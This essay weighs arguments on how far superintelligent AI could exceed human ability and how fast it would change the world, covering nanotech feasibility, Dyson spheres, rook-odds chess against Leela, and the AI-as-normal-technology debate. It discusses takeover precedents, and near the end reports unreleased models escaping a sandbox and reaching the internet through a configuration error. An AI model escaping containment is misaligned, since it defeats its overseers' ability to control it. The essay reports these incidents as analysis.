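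People who side with Yudkowsky reply that an AI wouldn't have to predict every molecule. It could choose unusually stiff parts whose behavior is easy to calculate, and it would need only one design that worked. Both points are reasonable, but a machine with many new parts still requires a great many correct predictions.

Suppose a design depends on 200 untested predictions, and any single mistake ruins it. If each prediction has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the design has a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of working the first time. That chance rises to 82 percent if each prediction is 99.9 percent likely to be right, and falls to about 1 in 30,000 if each is 95 percent likely.

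Engineers sometimes get a complicated machine right at the first attempt. The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold itself after its launch in December 2021, where no repair crew could reach it. NASA had counted 344 possible failures, any one of which could have ended the mission, and none of them happened. For a 90 percent chance of success, each of the 344 items had to be about 99.97 percent reliable. The engineers achieved this reliability by using parts and materials they had tested on the ground for years, so Webb's success at the first attempt depended on many earlier trials.

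An AI might try many designs at once instead. If 1,000 designs each had an independent 1 percent chance of working, at least one would almost certainly work. But designs from the same simulations would have the same mistakes. If the simulations understated how strongly the parts stick together, all 1,000 machines could jam.

An AI therefore looks very unlikely to build a self-copying molecular factory without repeated trials, unless it can find parts that are much more predictable than any chemists know of. But needing trials might not delay it for long. If the work took 200 rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before, it would take almost 17 years at a month per round, nearly four years at a week, and less than seven months at a day. Nobody knows how many rounds it would take, or how quickly an AI with good robots could finish each one.

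### What it would take to build a Dyson sphere

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that hardly anyone tries to estimate such numbers. Its main example comes from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop, within a year or two, "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Other writers add Dyson spheres, vast collections of solar panels around a star that would capture most of its light.

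Epoch AI divides this kind of forecast into two claims. The first is that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all AI research, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant AIs could then build such technologies within a couple of years. That depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which people making these forecasts seldom try to work out.

The essay proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimate how long the job would take. Its writers could think of only one public example of this exercise. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks.

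In response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI argues that we don't need to predict this to know some of what it could do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The reasoning works in only one direction, because smarter AIs might still develop a technology that the expert-level ones couldn't.

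The essay also gives examples of similar work that succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years ahead of time. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples from the successes. Both men were also right about what was possible but did not show that it would come soon, whereas Cotra's forecast is mainly about speed.

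Epoch AI doesn't estimate how long a Dyson sphere would take to build, but the time depends on how quickly the energy supply can double. The Sun gives off about 2⁴⁴ times as much power as people now use, so the supply would have to double 44 times. At one doubling every four weeks, in line with Binder's estimate, that would take a little over three years.

But his system stands on the ground, and the Earth receives only enough sunlight for about 13 of those doublings. The other 31 would have to happen in space, and one common proposal is to get the material by taking Mercury apart. Lifting all of that material out of Mercury's own gravity would require about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which is almost 3 billion years of humanity's present energy use but only 80 minutes of the Sun's output. The builders would have to use each set of panels to power the mining for the next. The 31 doublings in space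 would take about two and a half years if each took a month, or 31 years if each took a year.

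## How far above human skill there is room to go

Forecasts about space industry or molecular machines often assume that AIs could become much better than any person at the thinking involved, but on some tasks that is impossible. Two people who know noughts and crosses well always draw, and a superintelligence playing either of them would draw too.

Headroom is the gap on a given task between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none. Chess has a lot, and the Elo rating system gives a rough measure of it. If a draw counts as half a point, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect an average score per game of

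1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 is the human record. The strongest programs are rated about 3500, although the scales for people and programs don't match exactly. A program rated 600 points above Carlsen at his peak would score about 97 percent against him. Go also has plenty of room above human skill. In January 2018, the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone start and still beat him.

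Nobody knows how much better than humans an AI could be at politics or invention. There is no perfect politician to compare people with, and no one can rerun an election a thousand times to see how much better a campaign could have gone.

A task can have a lot of headroom and still offer low returns to intelligence. Medicine could be much better than it is, but a doctor who became twice as clever would still have to wait for trial results. Returns can also be high where there is little headroom. A child learning noughts and crosses needs only a little thought to go from losing regularly to playing perfectly, after which more thought gains her nothing.

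### The case for low returns

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less intelligent than people in most other ways. Kelly expects AIs to be just as uneven. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution, which together outdo us at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

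Kelly is right that no single scale ranks all minds. But one mind can be better than another on nearly every dimension, and we can see that without a common scale. Squirrels are better than us at finding acorns, but that gives them little influence over what happens to the woods. Machines that each did one thing well transformed the world, so the comparison with machines is also poor support for expecting things to continue as they are.

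He also asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us". For chess and Go, the evidence is overwhelming. On other hard tasks, it would be an odd coincidence if the limit were exactly at our level. The human brain probably stopped growing partly because babies with large heads are hard to give birth to and large brains need a lot of energy. Neither constraint has anything to do with how good a mathematician or a doctor could be. There is therefore likely to be some room above human skill on most hard tasks, but we can't tell from this how much.

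Kelly is right that thinking is only one input to science, which makes the returns to greater intelligence lower than the room above human skill alone would suggest. He calls the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back "thinkism", and he writes that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The collider claim goes too far, since Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with measurements that were already decades old.

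François Chollet, whom Yudkowsky was answering with his air conditioner example, puts more weight on surroundings. In the passages MIRI quotes, he argues that a mind's ability depends on its body, its upbringing and the culture around it. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He also argues that people with very high IQs today don't gain power or solve bigger problems in proportion to their intelligence, so he expects a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve little more than a smart person does.

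The computer scientist Boaz Barak partly agrees. He thinks the people who changed history usually needed more than intelligence to do it. He mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

Yudkowsky answers in MIRI's reply that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten (0.5¹⁰), which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. He concludes that nearly all members of a species share the same complicated mental machinery, and that Einstein had much the same brain as everyone else, only slightly better tuned. Similarly, height matters in basketball even though it is a poor guide to which professional players score the most points.

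This reply shows that Chollet's evidence from IQ is weak, but it isn't evidence that the returns are high. For that, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started in 2017 with only the rules of Go and, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything people had learned about the game. In Go, at least, the range of human ability didn't show how much better play could get.

### Is there a free lunch?

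Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who writes the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, makes a more mathematical objection based on David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems. According to these theorems, a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others, so every method does equally well on average over all possible problems.

The idea is easy to check with coins. Suppose a program is given the results of two tosses and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three tosses. Each opening pair appears in two of them, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so any rule the program uses will be right for exactly four of the eight.

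But this result assumes that all eight sequences are equally likely, and the real world has patterns. MIRI's reply illustrates the difference with a rule of Laplace's. After M heads and N tails, it sets the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for instance, the rule gives a 67 percent chance of heads. It soon does better than treating every toss as 50–50 if the coin is biased, and hardly any worse if the coin is fair.

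Hoel knows that the theorems have a narrow scope, so he proposes the looser principle that improving a mind for one purpose makes it worse for others. No animal could withstand heat and multiply as well as a bacterium from a deep-sea vent and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, he argues that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination.

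One of his readers replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorems. A mind has to trade one ability for another only when it is as good at everything as its size allows, and humans may be a long way from that point. The reader also noted that software is more flexible than a body. A computer can store a Go program and a poker program and run whichever it needs, while an orca cannot exchange its body for a bacterium's.

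Hoel first published the essay in 2017. In a later note he accepts that a single AI can now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI as general as a human in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible. This is a large concession, because the principle was meant as an argument against such broad ability. The remaining point is that a specialist often uses fewer resources than a generalist for any one job, so a superintelligence would probably use many specialised programs, as people do.

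### Intelligence or accumulated knowledge?

Yudkowsky is right that 2017 would look like magic to people in 1517, but this is an odd example of the power of intelligence, because those people had the same kind of brain as we do. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. Techne has changed enormously over the centuries, with little change in human intelligence.

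A baby moved from 1517 to 2017 could grow up to design air conditioners, so nearly all of the technological gap between those years must come from knowledge, tools, institutions and a population about fifteen times as large, rather than from better brains. The example shows that technology could improve enormously after 1517, but not that better brains would have improved it sooner. That conclusion also requires assuming that a superintelligence would acquire new knowledge much faster than people did, which sceptics dispute.

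Chimpanzees are a better example because people have tested whether a human upbringing gives them human abilities. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes took a newborn chimpanzee, Viki, into their home and raised her like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Her upbringing did not give her a human's abilities, so the difference between the species must lie largely in the brain.

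A better brain was not enough by itself either. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived by hunting and gathering. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at problems about objects, quantities and space, but they were far better at learning from others. This suggests much of our advantage came from a talent for learning other people's discoveries, which took thousands of generations to accumulate. An AI would not have to wait that long, because it would start with all of those discoveries.

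Some people cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas to show that a small group with an advantage can overthrow a much larger one. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that such cases show a takeover may require only a small advantage.

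The baby test has the same result here as for 1517. The Spaniards were not cleverer than the Incas, but they had steel, horses and guns, and Pizarro knew how Hernán Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler a decade earlier. Smallpox had probably killed the previous Inca emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico, Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies. The conquests are evidence that a small force can win if it has better technology and can exploit its opponents' divisions, but they don't tell us about returns to intelligence.

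These examples also include only successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and many of the same advantages, but only four of the party survived.

### Playing chess without a rook

In historical cases, the effects of intelligence are mixed with those of other factors. Chess players can separate skill from resources by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. The size of the handicap is known, so the results show how much extra skill it takes to make up for it.

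In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal considers the claim that a superintelligence could overcome any shortage of resources with a good enough plan. He had a chess rating of about 1,100 and played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which started without a rook. He needed about 20 games to draw and another 30 to win. An amateur with a large enough head start can beat a superhuman player, so the claim is false for chess.

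But Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. It chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is far behind, it rates nearly every move as losing, and those ratings do little to favor the moves a person would find confusing. Several people outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have since adapted Leela, another very strong program, for odds games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in such games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. Sometimes the program should even give up more pawns to do so.

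The odds versions also avoid even exchanges of pieces. Larry Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, even though the difference is the same. Most of the reports come from Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers and so has a stake in the project, but the games are public.

The table gives some results. Blitz games last a few minutes per player, bullet games are faster, and in classical games each player has 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move.

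| Leela's handicap | Type of game | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | Bullet | Hikaru Nakamura | Even |
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | Classical | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 22–9 |
| A queen for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

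Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, was surprised to lose the match at rook odds. Xiong's is the only result in the table in which the human came out ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes Kaufman's offer of $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games against a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Xiong won the prize, and he lost more games than he won on his first day.

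The classical games were a stricter test. They took place in November 2025 at a club in Jerusalem, where the organisers could rule out cheating and paid prizes for wins and draws. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 percent. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 155 points over opponents who averaged 2166, or a rating of 2321 when starting a rook down. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), humans won only when they played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as judged by Stockfish.

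Leela, playing without a rook, had a rating of 2909 in fast games against top-50 grandmasters, almost 600 points higher than against players with classical time. The difference comes largely from the humans' extra thinking time, since Leela played at blitz speed in both cases. In a 40-move game, a classical player has about 25 times as long as a blitz player who starts with three minutes and gains two seconds per move. Each doubling of thinking time was worth about 125 points, but this figure is rough because the opponents were different too.

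The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical chess, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook (rook odds), and about 2600 when it starts without a knight (knight odds). Other evidence for the knight-odds estimate is mixed. Leela beat a player rated 2463 at knight odds in Jerusalem, but in January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led his classical match against Leela at the same odds by 4 to 3 with one game to go, so he could no longer lose the match (Blass 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

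These results are evidence against the view that skill cannot make up for a serious lack of resources. They also support titotal's basic point, because for every handicap there is some human strong enough to win, and people do much better when they have time to think. The most useful lesson may be that an experiment with Stockfish underestimated what skill could do because nobody had yet built a program for playing from behind.

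Chess could understate or overstate how far skill can make up for a material disadvantage. It could understate it because a player who starts without a rook can replace it only by promoting a pawn, and can't win over the opponent's pieces, whereas a person or an AI with few resources can earn money and find allies. It could overstate it because both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, and Leela learned from an enormous number of practice games, whereas an AI could not practise taking over a country a million times. The humans in these matches also had to play alone and obey the rules. A government that was losing to an AI could call for help, switch off the AI's computers or use other AIs against it.

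### Does progress stop at the human level?

If human ability were close to the limit on most tasks, AI progress should slow as systems approached that limit. In mathematics there is little sign of such a slowdown. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, the best AI solved about 5 percent of them. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

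The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and the later score is for a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a solver as good as Astra should have scored more than 50 percent on the rest of the set.

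A test like this can't measure much of the room above human skill, though, because mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers. At most, it can show that an AI has caught up with them. Unsolved problems are a better guide. Epoch AI has a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra solved two of them, which no person had done, within the test's fixed budget. The other 66 could be too hard for Astra or solvable with a larger budget, and a few may be too hard for anyone.

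Astra was less impressive on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. Chollet created the ARC series to test how well a system learns something new, and humans can solve every game in this one. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up, which is the same for all models. It scored 99.9 percent on another set-up, which had features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its notes and history. When the test was released in March, the best score was about half a percent.

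The standard score is evidence that a system can do research-level mathematics and still be worse than ordinary people at working out an unfamiliar game, which supports Kelly's view that AIs will be uneven. But the weak spots don't seem to last long. A rise from half a percent to 62.7 percent in under six months suggests that human skills of this kind are not hard to reach.

AI's gains are clearest where a computer can check the answers. A computer can mark millions of attempts at a problem with a known solution, and training can then strengthen whatever led to the correct ones. The same is true of games, where the rules determine who won. Peace treaties can't be marked on that scale, and there is less evidence from outside these fields. AI forecasters have only recently matched the best humans, and AI persuaders outperformed humans mainly by writing more in the same time.

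Diplomats might be much further from the best possible performance than chess players are, because they get so little feedback. So the fact that answers in a field are hard to check doesn't show that there is less room to improve on human skill. But an AI would get little feedback too, so it could have a lot of room to improve and no good way of finding out which changes were improvements.

### Many skills in many copies

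An AI that was no better than the best human at any single task might still transform the world by combining expertise in many fields. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is an expert in any given field, and that being an expert in one field doesn't affect the odds of being an expert in another. Out of eight billion people, about 80 would be experts in any two given fields, and probably nobody would be an expert in any three. In reality, expertise overlaps more than this, but people who are first-rate at virology, contract law and chip design are still very rare.

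When Cole Wyeth asked why one AI should have every rare human skill, the best answer available was that language models knew a little about everything. The evidence is now stronger, because one model, GPT-6 Astra, has solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 and 49 of 50 expert-level problems in theoretical physics. But mathematics and theoretical physics are closely related, and both have answers that are easy to check.

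Copying matters at least as much as breadth. Each new surgeon has to train from the beginning, which takes more than ten years. Once a company has trained an AI, it can run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough chips. Barak rejects much of the talk about superintelligence, but he accepts that having more minds that work faster would speed up scientific discovery, even if they were only average.

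A chess game from 1999 suggests that numbers alone don't always help. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum with four chess masters to guide them. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky uses the game to argue that human brains combine inefficiently, because people can exchange ideas only as fast as they can talk or type. That is probably part of the reason Kasparov won. But the game is also a reason for caution about how much copying an AI would help, since a thousand copies of an average chess player might share their thoughts perfectly and still miss moves that Kasparov would find.

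Copies help most with work that can be split up, or where anyone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of success and that a computer can check the result. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once, and 5,000 have a 99 percent chance. But without a way to check the answers, nobody could pick out a correct one from the thousands of wrong ones. Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes. If none of them can produce the necessary idea, running more of them won't help.

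Even a vast number of fast researchers would have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky guesses in MIRI's reply that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use ordinary computers, AI research might go only 50 times faster. By the formula for bottlenecks, his guess implies that about 2 percent of the work would take just as long however fast the researchers thought. If that share were 20 percent, research would go five times faster. If it were 60 percent, as in the rough estimate for software releases, research would go less than twice as fast. Nobody has measured the share for AI research.

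## The business-as-usual position

Even if AI research went 50 times faster, hospitals, factories and courts would still have to decide what to do with the results, and the people in them would still work at human speed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predicted a ceiling on AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion, make the best case for business as usual, and they base it on this delay. They made the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and restated it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

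They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale. But they think those effects will take decades, because after someone invents a method, a company has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with one are early adopters.

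Electricity, for example, had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electricity until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Because the delay came from the need for these changes, a better dynamo would hardly have shortened it.

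Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they suspect sepsis. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car has to be fairly safe before anyone can send it out to collect more data.

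None of this depends on the slogan that intelligence is not magic. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In 2025, some people adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these people might have misunderstood the view, which predicts slow effects even if AI improves rapidly.

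That makes their position much stronger than the not-magic argument. It includes a specific cause of delay, and historians can check how long the same cause delayed earlier technologies. But institutions are less rigid than physical laws. Americans did about 7 percent of their paid workdays at home in 2019 and about 60 percent in May 2020. Adoption of video calls had lagged years behind their invention, but the lag ended within weeks once employers had a strong enough reason.

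The comparison with electricity has critics too. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman agrees that AI is not magic but finds it far more unknowable than electricity. Factory owners knew what a motor would do when they bought it, while people who buy an AI system often find out only afterwards. This could make buyers more cautious about adopting AI, but it also makes AI's effects harder to predict from history.

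Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are more powerful than their ancestors because of tools and knowledge, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather limit the power people give to AI systems than worry about how intelligent the systems are. For example, a bank can let a program recommend loans without letting it move money.

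The distinction is sound but may be hard to maintain. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than to let the program choose every move. If running a company became like that, the manager would keep the formal power while an AI made the decisions.

### The AI Futures Project's replies

The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes better than people at virtually everything within a few years. Scott Alexander and others in the group responded to the normal-technology thesis in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

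They argue that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool while its doctors quietly consult ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. They think AI spreads this way because using it is much like asking a junior colleague for help, so nobody has to install anything or retrain.

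Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that access to AI is not the same as use. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that figure included the use of software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The 12 and 76 percent figures can't both describe the same habit among the same doctors, so the two surveys probably covered different uses or different doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

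Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the average user, but their opponents' forecast depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies need nobody's permission to use their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and it needs separate study. Governments fit their thesis best. American air traffic controllers, for example, still rely on mid-20th-century technology.

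On the speed of learning, Alexander and his colleagues point out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If so, learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades, and an AI that learned more from each hour on the road would need fewer hours. One of their readers objected that a learner's brain may already have much of what driving requires. That may explain why teenagers learn quickly, but it doesn't rule out machines learning quickly too.

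A better defence of Narayanan and Kapoor is that many of the limits they describe, such as the rules for testing drugs or policies on people, don't depend on how fast anyone learns.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, partly because, like Kevin Kelly, they think intelligence has no single scale. Alexander and his colleagues answer with a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used similar arguments to conclude that no machine could ever be larger than a person. It's hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. This is a good answer to the complaint about scales, but it doesn't address the point about power, because a jumbo jet can't take off without fuel or a runway.

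In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they felt that Alexander had mostly talked past them. Alexander cares most about their disagreement over recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design better AIs, which then do the same. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years and to overcome most other limits. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove a bottleneck outside the machine. But they add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AIs do achieve self-improvement.

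### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 both sides signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides broadly agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all".

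Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody will build a superintelligence in the next few years, because they think AI can reach that level only through long experience in the real world, not by training in a laboratory. They do not claim that a superintelligence built that soon would leave the world much as it is, since it would be at least as capable as a strong AGI at nearly every kind of thinking. A sceptic who cites them in support of step 4 applies their theory to a case where they say it would have failed.

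They still disagree widely about dates. The three signatories who co-wrote *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median estimates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Their shared forecasts for this decade were modest. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open Erdős problems make the second forecast look too cautious, although mathematics is a special case because it requires no experiments.

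According to a contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could argue at length about whether a given assistant passes that test. The signatories of the joint statement said they were working on better measures.

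### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Step 4 of the not-magic argument infers business as usual from the claim that nothing very strange will happen. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. They broke no physical law, and H. G. Wells had already described atomic bombs dropped from aircraft in a 1914 novel. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and less than seven years later a single bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima. A sceptic in 1939 could have argued from the true premise that physicists can't do magic to the false conclusion that war would go on much as before.

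Nuclear weapons spread slowly, but that did not make them a normal technology. Eighty years after the first ones were built, only nine countries have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, yet they transformed relations between the great powers. The share of firms or countries that use a technology can therefore be a poor guide to how much it matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not nuclear power stations. An accident at a power station mostly harms people nearby, and in many countries public opposition held the industry back. Seventy years after the first nuclear power station supplied a grid, nuclear power provides about 9 percent of the world's electricity.

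The comparison is reasonable for AI that companies sell to banks and hospitals, but it doesn't cover the military uses that most worry the AI Futures Project. The comparison also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general view that society shapes what a technology does. Bombs and power stations use the same chain reaction, so physics cannot explain why one led to an arms race and the other to planning disputes.

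Step 4 could also be true even if step 3 were false. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But it was loud and expensive to run, many countries would not let it fly supersonically over land, and the airlines retired it in 2003. A superintelligence could invent something astonishing that regulators kept off the market for years or that nobody would pay to build.

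Some believers in AI overlook this. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that people who write about AGI treat it like the alchemists' universal solvent, as if it would dissolve the impurities of human institutions and leave only progress. This is "magic" in the sense of getting any result on demand.

### Adoption, jobs and revenue in 2026

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that 22 percent of US firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18 percent eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took until about 1919 to supply half the power in American factories, 37 years after Edison's station opened. The comparison overstates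 how fast AI is spreading relative to electricity, because a firm that uses a chatbot for one task counts as a user, while those factories ran half their machinery on electricity.

The wider economy looks normal so far. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about risk but accepts their view of the labour market. He notes that growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 percent, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

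Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. AI could explain the gap, but so could rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and ChatGPT was released that November, so either explanation predicts fewer jobs for young programmers from about the same time.

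In their original 2025 study, the three economists compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally. They still found a gap, even when they excluded technology companies. But a firm that is short of money might cut trainee programmers before other staff whether or not it uses AI. The interest-rate explanation therefore remains possible, though it has to account for the gap outside the technology industry.

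Revenue is the best evidence for fast change. The AI Futures Project suggests that what people are willing to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. By that measure, adoption is very rapid. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $81 billion by the end of October.

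Still, $81 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of the world's annual output, and a company can pay for AI long before it learns to profit from it. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 45 percent, presumably from one quarter to the next. That pace would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, notes that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, eleven times its run rate and nearly all for computing capacity. If growth stalls, a shortage of capital could therefore limit AI long before it reaches any physical limit.

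Some AI companies have already slowed down out of caution. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out and fixed the flaws they found.

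The pauses show that a company may slow down voluntarily, even when racing its rivals, but 11 days is very short compared with the decades electrification took. The incidents are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks arise in deployment rather than development, because neither model was on sale. They could fairly reply that a model with access to tools inside a company is already deployed, but then slow adoption by everyone else offers no protection against it.

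### How much capability serious harm requires

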